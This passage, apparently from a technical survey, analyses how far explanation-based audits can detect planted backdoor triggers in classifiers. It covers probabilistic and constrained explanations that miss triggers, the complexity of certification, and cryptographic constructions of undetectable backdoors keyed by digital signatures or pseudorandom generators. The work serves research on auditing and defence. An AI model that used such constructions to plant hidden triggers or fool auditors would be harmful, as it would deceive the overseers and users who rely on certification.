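The lender's classifier shows the effect if the attacker's trigger uses ten flags instead of two. For a denied applicant with x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1 and all flags at 0, every exact explanation must include a flag. But fixing only x1 and x2 preserves the denial on 1,023 of every 1,024 completions, so {x1, x2} is a valid probabilistic explanation at δ = 0.999, even though it contains no flag.

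The guarantee limits shorter patterns more tightly. Completions containing a given m-bit pattern outside S make up a fraction 2^−m of the total, and the decision can change on at most 1 − δ of all completions. If r is the share of completions containing the pattern on which the decision changes, then r ≤ 2^m(1 − δ). With δ = 0.999, a three-bit pattern can change the decision on at most 0.8% of the completions that contain it, but for ten bits the bound exceeds 100% and excludes nothing. With δ = 0.95, the bound exceeds 100% at five bits. Even the three-bit bound is an average over inputs that share S, and the input the auditor explained could be one of the exceptions.

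Exact patterns are much rarer when the inputs are pixels. If each of nine pixels must have one particular grey level out of 256, a random completion contains the pattern with probability about 2 × 10⁻²². A trigger that only requires all nine pixels to be in the brighter half of the scale would be easier to catch, but it would still appear in only one completion in 512.

Raising δ helps only if the auditor can check that an explanation meets it. Wäldchen and colleagues note that sampling often gives a good estimate of the probability in practice. But 1,000 random completions have a 38% chance of missing a particular ten-bit pattern and a 99.9% chance of missing a particular twenty-bit one.

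Searching for a small set can even favour dropping the features that would expose a trigger. Izza and colleagues point out that removing a feature from S can raise the probability instead of lowering it. This happens in the lender's original two-flag classifier for the denial of (0,0,1,1,0). Fixing x1, x2 and t1 preserves the denial on half of the completions, because the other half have t2 = 1, which completes the trigger. Dropping t1 raises the share to three quarters.

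Probabilistic explanations can still be useful after an incident. When all ten flags are 1 and the trigger has turned that applicant's denial into an approval, any set that reaches δ = 0.999 must contain all ten. This depends on the classifier, because the earlier proof that every explanation of a flipped input contains a changed feature doesn't hold for probabilistic explanations. The original input may be one of the rare exceptions they allow.

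*On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (2022) contrasts relevant sets, which assume that all completions are equally likely, with *probabilistic sufficient explanations*, which use the distribution of the data. If the trigger never occurs in the data, its probability falls from 2^−m to zero, and a probabilistic sufficient explanation can omit it even at δ = 1.

### Checks on a baseline or a sample

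Some methods check far fewer inputs. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) describes *baseline* sufficient reasons, which are tested by replacing all features outside S with fixed values, such as a mask token in a text. Each test takes one run of the network, but it proves only that the one resulting input keeps its class. With a black baseline image, for example, the test never includes a white patch outside S.

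Bassan and colleagues also train networks to output an explanation with each decision. This avoids a computationally intensive search afterwards, but an auditor who distrusts the trainer would have to verify each explanation separately, since the trainer produced it.

In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) study explanations that need to hold only on the inputs in a dataset. Testing one takes time proportional to the number of features times the number of rows, and the auditor doesn't need access to the network's internals. However, explanations of different classes may no longer contradict each other. In their example, a mouse is a mammal because it milks its young, and an eagle isn't one because it lays eggs. Both explanations fit a dataset that doesn't include a platypus, which milks its young and lays eggs. The earlier method of eliminating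 candidate triggers relied on explanations of different classes contradicting each other, so it fails for explanations that come from a sample.

### Explanations that count only plausible inputs

Cooper and Amgoud observe that a dataset acts as an artificial constraint that rules out all other inputs. Constraints can also describe real limits. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, consider two drugs that doctors never prescribe together. The explanation "drug A and not drug B" can then be shortened to "drug A". They treat the classifier as undefined on inputs that violate the constraint. A set of feature values explains a decision if every permitted input that contains it gets the same class, and if dropping any value would break this guarantee.

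Each ordinary explanation provably contains a constrained one, so adding constraints never makes the shortest explanation longer. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extracted rules such as "a husband is married" from datasets and used them as constraints. For a network that predicts income from census data, the constraints reduced the average size of the smallest explanation from 7.51 features to 3.00.

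Gorji and Rubin require that an explanation not depend on the classifier's behaviour outside the constraint, so constrained explanations can miss a trigger completely. Suppose the lender's constraint is that the two flags are never both 1. The tampered classifier and an untampered one agree on all 24 permitted inputs, so they have identical explanations and no number of explanations can distinguish them. For example, under this constraint, the only explanation for the denial of (0,0,1,0,0) is {x1,x2} for both classifiers.

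A constrained explanation can also leave out the only feature that a classifier uses. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a classifier that assigns class 1 when f1 is 0 and ignores f2. If the constraint says that f2 is 1 whenever f1 is 1, then f2 = 0 is a valid explanation of class 1, because it implies f1 = 0. An attacker who violates the constraint by setting f1 to 1 while f2 stays 0 changes the class, even though the explanation's condition is still met. Cooper and Amgoud propose keeping only the explanations that cover as many permitted inputs as possible, which here leaves f1 = 0. This remedy still doesn't consider inputs that the constraint excludes.

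Contrastive explanations change in the opposite direction. Yu and colleagues prove that every constrained contrastive explanation contains an unconstrained one. In the income network, the smallest contrastive explanation averaged 1.40 features without constraints and 2.15 with them. An auditor who used the larger number as the minimum size of a trigger would overestimate how many features an attacker needs to change.

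### Which inputs should count

Those who favour constraints argue that exact explanations guard against cases that can never occur. An exact explanation of a handwritten 7 must fix enough pixels to preserve the decision even if the remaining pixels form most of an 8, or television static. Yu and colleagues say that accounting for such combinations makes explanations unnecessarily long. Bassan and colleagues add that inputs mixing values from different sources can be so unlike the training data that the network's response is a misleading guide to which features are sufficient. Long explanations also exclude few stamp positions, which makes them less useful to an auditor looking for triggers.

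Constraints can exclude triggers because attackers choose implausible inputs on purpose. A program that extracts rules from clean digits could correctly conclude that the corner pixel Gu and colleagues used as a trigger is always dark in those images, and so exclude the trigger from consideration. Izza and Marques-Silva argue that inputs that are unlikely under a distribution can still occur, and that estimating the distribution from a tiny fraction of possible inputs can introduce errors. Bassan and colleagues accept that safety-critical systems may need a guarantee over all the alternatives in a domain.

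For triggers, the second argument is stronger unless something enforces the constraint. A form that lets applicants choose only one month of birth makes it impossible to submit two, so an auditor can ignore such inputs, but nothing prevents a person from putting a sticker on a stop sign. The lender could reject every application with both flags set. This would disable the trigger and make the constrained explanations valid for the system as a whole, but someone would have to think of that rule first. Enforcing all extracted rules is riskier. Yu and colleagues' rules were over 99% accurate on held-out data on average, but there were about 2,000 per dataset, so together they might reject many legitimate inputs. Their method can at least list the rules an explanation relied on, so an auditor can check whether the system enforces them.

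A certificate against stickers needs a domain between these extremes, made up of plausible images with any permitted stamp added, even an implausible one. This domain is easy to define for a finite test set, and an explanation with a radius of k changed pixels covers one image with every stamp of up to k pixels. Covering all plausible photographs would require an exact definition of plausibility.

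The table compares the definitions for a single explained input v and triggers whose footprint misses the explanation S.

| Form of explanation | Domain covered | Triggers excluded | Triggers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every input that agrees with v on S | All, whatever their content | None |
| Distance-restricted, each pixel changes by at most 0.25 | Nearby inputs that agree with v on S | Faint patterns | White patches on a dark background |
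| Distance-restricted, at most k features change | Inputs that agree with v on S and differ in at most k features | All patterns of up to k features | Patterns that change more than k features |
| Probabilistic, uniform completions | At least a share δ of the inputs that agree with v on S | None for certain on v; short patterns that flip many completions | Patterns of about log₂(1/(1 − δ)) bits or more |
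| Baseline | One input | Only a pattern that v with the baseline values filled in already contains | Nearly all |
| Sample-based | Rows of the dataset that agree with v on S | Patterns that give a row of the dataset when added to v | Patterns absent from the data |
| Constrained | Permitted inputs that agree with v on S | Patterns that keep v within the constraint | Patterns that violate the constraint |

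## How hard exact explanations are to compute

Exact explanations exclude triggers that the weaker forms can miss, but their guarantee must hold for every combination of values of the features they don't fix. A black-and-white image of 784 pixels has up to 2⁷⁸⁴ such combinations, or about 10²³⁶. Complexity theorists study whether any algorithm can avoid checking them one by one. They call an algorithm efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Here the input includes the network's weights and the image.

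### Checking whether a subset is sufficient

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a subset S is sufficient for an input v. If it isn't, some input agrees with v on S and gets a different class. Finding that input may take a long search, but anyone who has it can prove that S isn't sufficient by running the network once. A yes/no question is in *NP* if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in *coNP* if every "no" has one. "Can the decision change while S stays fixed?" is therefore in NP, and "Is S sufficient?" is in coNP.

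Some problems in NP are *NP-complete*, meaning an efficient algorithm for any one of them would give efficient algorithms for all of NP. Most theorists believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. The *coNP-complete* problems are the same problems with "yes" and "no" swapped, so an efficient algorithm for either kind would also solve the other.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proved that checking sufficiency is coNP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, the standard networks built from layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When the inputs are 0 or 1, a neuron that computes 1 − x acts as "not x", and one that computes x + y − 1 acts as "x and y". A network can therefore reproduce any logical formula without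 being much larger than the formula.

Deciding whether a formula is true for every setting of its variables is coNP-complete. To solve this problem with a sufficiency checker, one builds a network that computes the formula and runs it on any input. If the output is 0, the formula isn't always true. If the output is 1, the formula is always true exactly when the empty set is sufficient for that input. Barceló and colleagues also observe that checking sufficiency is this hard even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers.

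### Finding one minimal explanation

The deletion procedure of Ignatiev and colleagues makes one such check per feature. The table shows the procedure's steps on the lender's tampered classifier for the denial of (0,0,1,0,0). At each step, the solver searches for an approved input that matches the values still fixed.

| Feature to drop | Values still fixed | Solver's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
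| x1 | x2=0, x3=1, t1=0, t2=0 | (1,0,1,0,0) is an approval | Keep x1 |
| x2 | x1=0, x3=1, t1=0, t2=0 | (0,1,1,0,0) is an approval | Keep x2 |
| x3 | x1=0, x2=0, t1=0, t2=0 | No approval exists | Drop x3 |
| t1 | x1=0, x2=0, t2=0 | No approval exists | Drop t1 |
| t2 | x1=0, x2=0 | (0,0,0,1,1) is an approval | Keep t2 |

The explanation is {x1,x2,t2}. In the last step, the solver's counterexample contains the attacker's trigger, so an auditor who saves these counterexamples may have a working triggered input. But the first two steps produced ordinary approvals, and the solver's output doesn't distinguish them from the triggered one.

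A single pass is enough because fixing more features never breaks a guarantee. The procedure had to keep x1 when all four other features were fixed, so it would still need x1 with fewer of them fixed. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) notes that this property reduces the number of subsets to test from exponential to linear. A 784-pixel image therefore takes 784 solver calls.

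Bassan and Katz found that verifiers answer these calls quickly when all features but one are fixed, and slow down as the procedure frees more features. This helps an auditor who checks one stamp position at a time, because only nine pixels are free in each check.

### Finding the smallest explanation

A minimal explanation can be larger than the smallest one possible. Bassan and Katz give an example of a small network with three yes/no input features, all set to 1. The procedure ends with the explanation {1,2} if it first drops feature 3, but with the smaller explanation {3} if it first drops features 1 and 2.

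Asking whether a decision has an explanation of at most k features means asking whether there *exists* a set of k features such that, *for all* settings of the others, the decision stays the same. Naming such a set does not give a proof that a computer can check quickly, because checking sufficiency is itself coNP-complete. Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*. Schaefer and Umans (2002), in *Completeness in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, define each level as the problems that would be in NP if questions from the level below could be answered in a single step. Theorists believe that the levels are all different. If so, even a perfect solver for NP problems would not be enough to solve a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem in polynomial time.

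Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for multilayer perceptrons. They started from a problem that Christopher Umans had shown to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is to decide whether some part of a formula's given implicant, with at most k values, already forces the formula to be true. Turning the formula directly into a network isn't enough, because an explanation of a full input could use features that the given implicant leaves open. They therefore made k + 1 copies of each of those features and required k + 1 versions of the formula to hold together, each with its own copies. An explanation of k features must leave at least one set of copies unused. It still forces the version with that set to be true, so it never needed the copied features.

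Ignatiev and colleagues find the smallest explanation by proposing candidates and collecting counterexamples, much as they do when listing a class's prime implicants. This takes exponentially many solver calls in the worst case.

Finding an explanation close to the smallest is also hard in general. Dick and Umans (2009) report in *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems* that Umans's problem stays Σ₂ᵖ-hard even if the answer can be larger than the smallest by a factor of n^(1−ε), where n is the length of the formula and ε is any positive constant. The given implicant is already within a factor of n of the smallest, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better result than returning it unchanged.

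Guarantees for individual inputs are still possible. Bassan and Katz run the deletion procedure while computing their lower bound. If they find an explanation of seven features and a lower bound of five, the explanation is at most 7/5 times as large as the smallest one. On another input the two numbers might be far apart.

An auditor can often do without the smallest explanation, since the earlier bound on a trigger's success rate holds for any sufficient subset.

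### Where the trigger questions fall

Questions about triggers have the same logical forms as questions about explanations, so the table ranks both by how hard they are to answer for multilayer networks with yes/no features.

| Question | Form | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How often does this pattern succeed on these n images? | n runs of the network | Polynomial time |
| Can some content on this footprint change the decision on this image? | There exists | NP-complete |
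| Does some pattern of at most k features succeed on a share θ of these n images? | There exists | NP-complete |
| Does this pattern force class t on every input? | For all | coNP-complete |
| Does this feature occur in some explanation of this decision? | There exists, for all | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does some pattern of at most k features force class t on every input? | There exists, for all | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
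| Does some pattern of at most k features succeed on a share θ of all inputs? | There exists, for a share θ | In NPᴾᴾ, which contains Σ₂ᵖ |

A perfect trigger, one that works on every input, is an implicant of its target class, so finding one with at most k features is the *shortest implicant* problem. Schaefer and Umans list this problem as Σ₂ᵖ-complete for logical circuits and as hard to approximate as finding a shortest implicant within a given implicant. Neural networks can reproduce circuits, so the result also applies to them.

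Limiting the search to patterns of k pixels, with k small, helps only a little. There are about 80 million ways to choose three pixels out of 784 and eight ways to set them to black or white. That makes about 640 million patterns, and each needs its own coNP-complete check. In *Compendium of Parameterized Problems at Higher Levels of the Polynomial Hierarchy*, De Haan and Szeider call running times that grow like the k-th power of the input size impractical for k above about 3. They also place Umans's version of the problem, for small k, in a class whose hardest problems apparently can't be encoded efficiently as a single solver call.

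Deciding whether a trigger exists becomes much easier if the trigger only has to work on n given images. Anyone who knows the trigger can prove that it works by running the network n times, so the problem is in NP. With one image, the problem is to decide whether changing at most k features can change the network's decision, which is already NP-complete.

Barceló and colleagues proved this case hard using the problem of deciding whether k points in a graph can be chosen so that every line touches at least one of them. They built a network with one feature per point, which outputs 1 exactly when the points whose features are set to 1 touch every line. If the starting input is all zeros, any change of k features that makes the network output 1 gives a solution to the graph problem.

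Proving that no such trigger exists for the test set is therefore in coNP, the same class as checking a single explanation. An auditor can give a solver the whole question as one set of constraints, with a copy of the network for each image and the same pattern values in every copy. Using explanations instead takes one solver call per image and stamp position, or 67,600 calls for 100 images and three-by-three stamps. Each call is smaller, but the result may be inconclusive because different images may need different stamps.

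Confirming that a proposed pattern is a trigger that works on a certain share of all inputs requires counting the inputs on which it works. Barceló and colleagues show that computing exact counts of this kind is complete for #P, the counting version of NP. The complexity class PP contains yes/no questions about such counts, for example whether a majority of inputs get a certain label. NPᴾᴾ contains the problems that would be in NP if any PP question could be answered in a single step.

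The counting step becomes easy if a margin of error is acceptable, because random sampling can then replace exact counts. Suppose the auditor draws test images at random from the distribution of interest, independently of how the network was built. There are about 3.2 × 10²⁵ combinations of a three-by-three greyscale stamp and one of ten target classes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, can be applied to all of them at once. It shows that with about 13,200 images, there is a 99.9% probability that no stamp's true success rate is more than five percentage points above its rate on the sample. A certificate for such a test set would therefore also cover the distribution, with a five-point margin. But finding the best stamp for the sample is still an NP-complete kind of search, now over 13,200 copies of the network.

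Huang and colleagues distinguish *necessary* features, which occur in every explanation of a decision, from *relevant* ones, which occur in at least one. A feature is necessary exactly when all the other features together are not sufficient for the decision, so testing for necessity takes one sufficiency check. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is in Σ₂ᵖ for neural networks. It is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard for them, because it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for classifiers that consist of "and" rules joined by "or", which networks can reproduce.

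In the denial of (0,0,1,0,0), x1 and x2 are necessary, the two flags are relevant but not necessary, and x3 is neither. An auditor who tested only for necessary features would miss both flags. Testing whether every explanation contains at least one flag works better and again takes only one check, but the auditor would have to know which pair to test.

For neural networks, checking whether a feature matters to *any* decision can be easier than checking whether it matters to one particular decision. The first question is in NP because a "yes" has a short proof, namely two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different classes.

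For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, the order of difficulty is reversed. Checking whether a subset is sufficient for one input takes linear time, but Bassan and colleagues show in their 2024 paper on local and global explanations that checking it for every input is hard. They use a list of whole numbers as the weights of the ordinary features and give one extra feature a weight of ½. With the right threshold, the extra feature changes the class only when the selected numbers add up to exactly a target T. Finding an input on which that feature matters therefore means finding numbers on the list that add up to T, a well-known NP-complete problem. A feature's influence can be hard to detect even in a model this simple, though a trigger that works only on such inputs could have a very low success rate.

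### Weaker guarantees and simpler models

Probabilistic explanations, which allow a small share of exceptions, are harder to minimise than exact ones. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NPᴾᴾ-complete. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) states the result for ½ ≤ δ < 1. Allowing a margin around δ lets sampling replace exact counting, as it does for triggers. Even then, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any positive constant.

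Finding a minimal probabilistic explanation is also hard. Removing a feature can raise the probability, so the deletion procedure may get stuck at a set from which no single feature can be removed, even though a much smaller subset would work. Bassan and colleagues (2026) proved that the problem remains hard for neural networks even when the data consist of one point. Testing a set then takes a single run of the network, with the features outside the set replaced by that point's values. But in their construction, the set of all features is the only valid answer exactly when a given formula can never be true, so finding a minimal set would be enough to determine whether the formula can be true.

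Decision trees are much easier to analyse than neural networks. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) gives polynomial-time algorithms for a range of explanation queries on trees, and proves the same queries NP-hard for random forests, boosted trees, multilayer perceptrons and networks with binary weights. But Barceló and colleagues show that finding the smallest explanation is NP-complete even for trees. For linear classifiers it takes polynomial time, because one can add features in order of importance until they guarantee the decision. Izza and colleagues avoid the hard problem of computing probabilistic explanations for trees by relaxing the definition, which lets them find a minimal set of features in polynomial time.

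Listing every explanation is harder still. De Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, note that the number of prime implicants can grow like 3ⁿ/n for n yes/no features, which is faster than the number of inputs, 2ⁿ. For a family of circuits that includes decision trees and decision diagrams, they give an algorithm that lists prime implicants one by one, in time polynomial in the circuit's size and the number found so far. This would suit an auditor looking for perfect triggers, because those are found among the implicants of the target class. Listing all the explanations of one decision seems to be harder, even for a decision tree. An algorithm that could do this in time polynomial in the length of the list could be used to list minimal hitting sets just as efficiently, which was a long-standing open problem when they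 wrote.

Researchers have also looked for kinds of neural network whose explanations are tractable to compute. A *neural additive model* processes each feature with its own small network and adds up the results. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the smallest explanation of such a model can be found with a linear number of solver calls. It then proves that the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again when each small network can take a few features, even if that number is fixed at a low constant.

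No additive model can reproduce the lender's tampered classifier, which approves (1,1,0,0,0) and (0,0,0,1,1) but denies (1,0,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,0,1). In an additive model, the scores of the first pair have the same total as the scores of the second pair, so if both inputs in the first pair reach the threshold, at least one in the second pair must reach it too. Adding a single term for the two flags together is enough to plant the trigger. An additive model can still have cruder triggers, such as one feature with a very large effect.

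### What worst-case results say about a submitted network

All these hardness results depend on conjectures that were still open in December 2026. If P = NP, which few theorists expect, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, and every question in the ranking except the last would have an efficient algorithm.

A more practical limitation is that the results concern the worst case. They show that no efficient algorithm gives the right answer for every network, but the proofs rely on networks whose weights encode logical puzzles, and ordinary training may never produce similar ones. De Haan and Szeider call the performance of modern solvers on NP-complete problems remarkable, and Barceló and colleagues list their own focus on the worst case as a limitation. Running times on trained networks therefore need to be measured experimentally.

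Complexity classes can also mislead about how long a computation takes in practice. Trying every three-by-three stamp counts as polynomial time because the number of stamps grows only in proportion to the size of the image, but there are too many for any auditor to finish. An exponential search over 20 yes/no features is easy, since it takes only about a million runs.

Asking the trainer to supply the proof would not remove the problem. The test-set question is NP-complete, so unless NP = coNP, which most theorists also doubt, some trigger-free networks have no short, quickly checkable proof that they are trigger-free. This applies to proofs in any format, whether or not they use prime implicants. Again, these may be networks that nobody would train.

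A solver's good record on honestly trained networks is poor evidence about a network that an attacker may have built, because the attacker can choose the weights directly and could encode a hard logic problem in a few neurons. A sound verifier would still not issue a false certificate, since it would run out of time without an answer. The auditor could refuse any network that the verifier can't handle, but this would turn away some clean ones.

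However, worst-case hardness doesn't give the attacker a way to build such a network. It implies that every efficient algorithm fails on some networks, but those networks may be hard to find. The attacker also needs a network whose trigger they know but everyone else would find hard to discover. Generating hard problems together with their solutions requires stronger, cryptographic assumptions.

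## What cryptography implies for any efficient certifier

Cryptographers routinely generate hard problems together with their solutions. Their basic tool is the *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but which no efficient algorithm can reverse on a typical output. Nobody has proved that such functions exist (a proof would also show that P ≠ NP), but digital signatures and most encryption depend on them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use these tools to plant triggers that only the attacker can use.

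Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company returns the network but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can work out which few details of any application to change, such as the last digits of the requested amount, to get it approved. Cryptographers call the tampered network and its key a *backdoor*. It is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered network from one produced by the honest training procedure, except with a *negligible* advantage over guessing. A negligible advantage shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the key length n grows.

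### What the auditor can see

A *black-box* auditor can only run the network on chosen inputs, while a *white-box* auditor can also read all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a separate theorem for each.

The black-box theorem covers every classifier and training procedure, and assumes only that one-way functions exist. The attacker uses a digital signature scheme, in which only someone with the secret key can sign a new message but anyone can check a signature with the public key. The tampered network treats part of its input as a message w, one feature y as the class the attacker wants, and n more features as a signature σ. If σ is a valid signature of (w, y), the network outputs class y. Otherwise it runs the original classifier. The attacker needs to change at most n + 1 features to activate the backdoor.

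The correct signature depends on the rest of the application, so no fixed pattern works on many inputs. A certificate that rules out fixed stamps, as Pham and Sun define them, could therefore be true of this network. The backdoor counts as a trigger only under a wider definition such as Kaneko's, which allows any yes/no condition on the input.

Someone who reads the weights may notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide. But even with the weights, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the tampered and original networks differ. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone produce a new one either.

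The white-box theorem covers far fewer networks, only those with one hidden layer of *random Fourier features*. Training draws the hidden weights at random, passes each weighted sum through a cosine, and fits only the output layer. The attacker follows this procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can then detect the backdoor, even given the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers. It also assumes that the fitted output layer keeps inputs from being too close to the decision boundary.

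Here the key is a list of numbers that the attacker can add to any input to flip the decision. If the input has d features, the key changes only about d^ε of them, where ε can be any positive constant. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a single hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative sums. Their proof assumes that it is hard to find a hidden direction involving few features in noisy data, a problem called sparse principal component analysis.

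### Forging a signature with a sufficiency checker

Suppose someone had an efficient program that could decide, for any network, whether a subset of features is sufficient. They could use it to forge signatures. The forger builds a network that denies every application unless it contains a valid signature for approval, which takes only the public key. To sign a message w, the forger then does the following:

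1. Set the message to w, the requested class to "approve" and every signature feature to 0. If the network approves this input, the zeros are a valid signature and the forger can stop.
2. Fix the message, the requested class and the first signature feature, and leave the other signature features open. Ask the checker whether the fixed features are sufficient for the denial.
3. If they aren't, some valid signature starts with 0, so keep the 0. If they are, every valid signature starts with 1, so change the feature to 1.
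4. Repeat for the next signature feature, keeping the values already found. Before each question, run the network with zeros in the remaining places and stop if it approves.

A valid signature exists because the holder of the secret key could produce one, so the procedure finds one after at most n questions, or 2,048 for a 2,048-bit signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient checker can answer all these questions correctly for more than a negligible share of keys. Worst-case complexity implies only that every efficient checker fails on some network. The cryptographic argument also gives a way to produce such networks, by generating new pairs of keys.

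An exact explanation would still reveal the backdoor in principle. Every input that the forger's network approves contains a valid signature, so any counterexample the deletion procedure found would be an input that triggers the backdoor. But finding one would require forging a signature, so no efficient solver can be expected to succeed.

Explaining an approval after an incident is much easier. If an investigator changes any one feature of the message or signature in a triggered application, the network will almost certainly deny it, because another approval would be a new forgery. Changing the requested class also produces a denial. Since each of these features can flip the decision alone, every explanation must include all of them, and the investigator can prove this by running the network once per feature. The investigator learns that the approval depended on every detail of the application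 but still cannot trigger another approval.

### Why a certifier may have to refuse honest networks

Suppose an efficient certifier against backdoors is sound, ignoring the rounding errors that can make real verifiers unsound. If it certified even 1% of honest networks, an auditor could use it to distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones, because a certificate would prove that a network was honest. White-box undetectability rules this out, so the certifier must refuse all but a negligible share of honest networks, including any that have no trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues describe undetectable backdoors as "a significant theoretical roadblock to certifying adversarial robustness".

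The same reasoning applies to audits based on explanations. If an efficient method produced explanations that were reliably larger for backdoored networks, or that reliably contained different features, checking for these differences would detect the backdoor.

Refusing to certify honest networks is a loss only if they qualify for a certificate. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the random Fourier feature construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. The same search must work on honest networks, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. A certifier would therefore be right to refuse these honest networks a certificate against all small changes. They may still qualify for a certificate against a single change that works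 on every input.

For fixed patterns, a simpler construction does produce honest networks that should be certified but can't be. A *pseudorandom generator* G stretches 128 random bits into 256 bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. Suppose the lender's network has 128 formatting flags and a 256-bit string r stored in its weights. It approves any application whose flags G maps to r, and otherwise follows the lender's rule on x1, x2 and x3.

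An attacker chooses secret flags s and sets r = G(s), which makes s a perfect trigger, while an honest developer chooses r at random. G can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the chance that any setting of the flags is a trigger for an honest network is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. No efficient algorithm can tell which way r was chosen. A sound, efficient certifier that checks for triggers in the flags must therefore refuse to certify nearly all honest networks, even though they have no such trigger.

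Exact explanations would distinguish an honest network from a tampered one. The flags have no effect in an honest network, so no explanation contains one, whereas every explanation of a denial by a tampered network contains at least one flag. An efficient method that always returns a sufficient subset must therefore include unnecessary flags in nearly all its explanations of denials by an honest network.

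### Ways around the refusal argument

No honest developer has a reason to build a network with such a lock, so an auditor could reject every network that contains one. In general, the refusal argument applies only to networks that an attacker can imitate, so a certifier can refuse those and still certify others.

Developers can also train networks to be easy to verify. Undetectability is always relative to an honest training procedure. If that procedure produces only networks that pass the certifier, an attacker imitating them must also produce a network that passes, and because the certifier is sound, that network has no trigger in the certified family. The black-box theorem covers every training procedure, but it doesn't contradict this, because the certifier reads the weights and would reject the network once the attacker added a working signature check.

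The trainer could also prove that they followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such a proof must cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those is enough to plant the white-box backdoors they construct. The client could supply the numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than training alone, and the proof doesn't help a client who is paying for the trainer's expertise and can't specify the procedure. It also doesn't protect against triggers that honest training leaves behind.

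The white-box theorems also cover only a narrow set of networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 constructions have a single layer with weights from a known random distribution, so the proof has a clear standard for an honest network. That paper extends the sparse principal component approach to pre-trained image classifiers with several layers. Kalavasis and colleagues had earlier covered arbitrary networks by using *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which scrambles a program so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two similarly sized programs with the same behaviour was scrambled. This technique is far too slow to use, and Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the honest networks in that result must contain scrambled circuits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that a third approach, which builds cryptographic functions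 into a language model's weights, makes the trigger hard to find but doesn't fully hide that the model has one.

Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks with three restrictions. The first layer must multiply the input by a fixed random matrix that compresses n features into m numbers. The remaining layers can be trained in any way, as long as they don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Every efficient training procedure for such networks has a backdoored version, and even an auditor with unlimited computing power can tell the two apart only with an advantage of about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

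Adding this backdoor's key to an input produces a distant input with almost the same output, rather than switching the network to a target class. This could make a recognition system treat two different things as the same. Nearly all honest networks must also have such pairs of inputs, because otherwise an exhaustive search for them would distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones. A certifier would therefore be right to refuse to rule out these pairs.

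| Construction | Networks covered | What the auditor sees | Assumption | Effect of the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Outputs only | One-way functions | Produces a chosen class |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Weights and training data | Hard lattice problems | Flips the decision |
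| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | Weights and training data | Hard sparse principal component analysis | Flips the decision |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights, with unlimited computing power | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping others from matching it | Makes distant inputs nearly indistinguishable to the network |

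### Which classes of function can be defended

An auditor who can't certify a network might still detect triggers while the network is in use. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a function f from a known class, then receives a randomly chosen input x\* to use as the trigger. The attacker replaces f with another function f\* from the class that gives a different answer on x\* but agrees with f on all but a share ε of inputs. The defender receives a full description of either f or f\*, together with a random input if the function is f or x\* if it is f\*, and must decide which function it was given.

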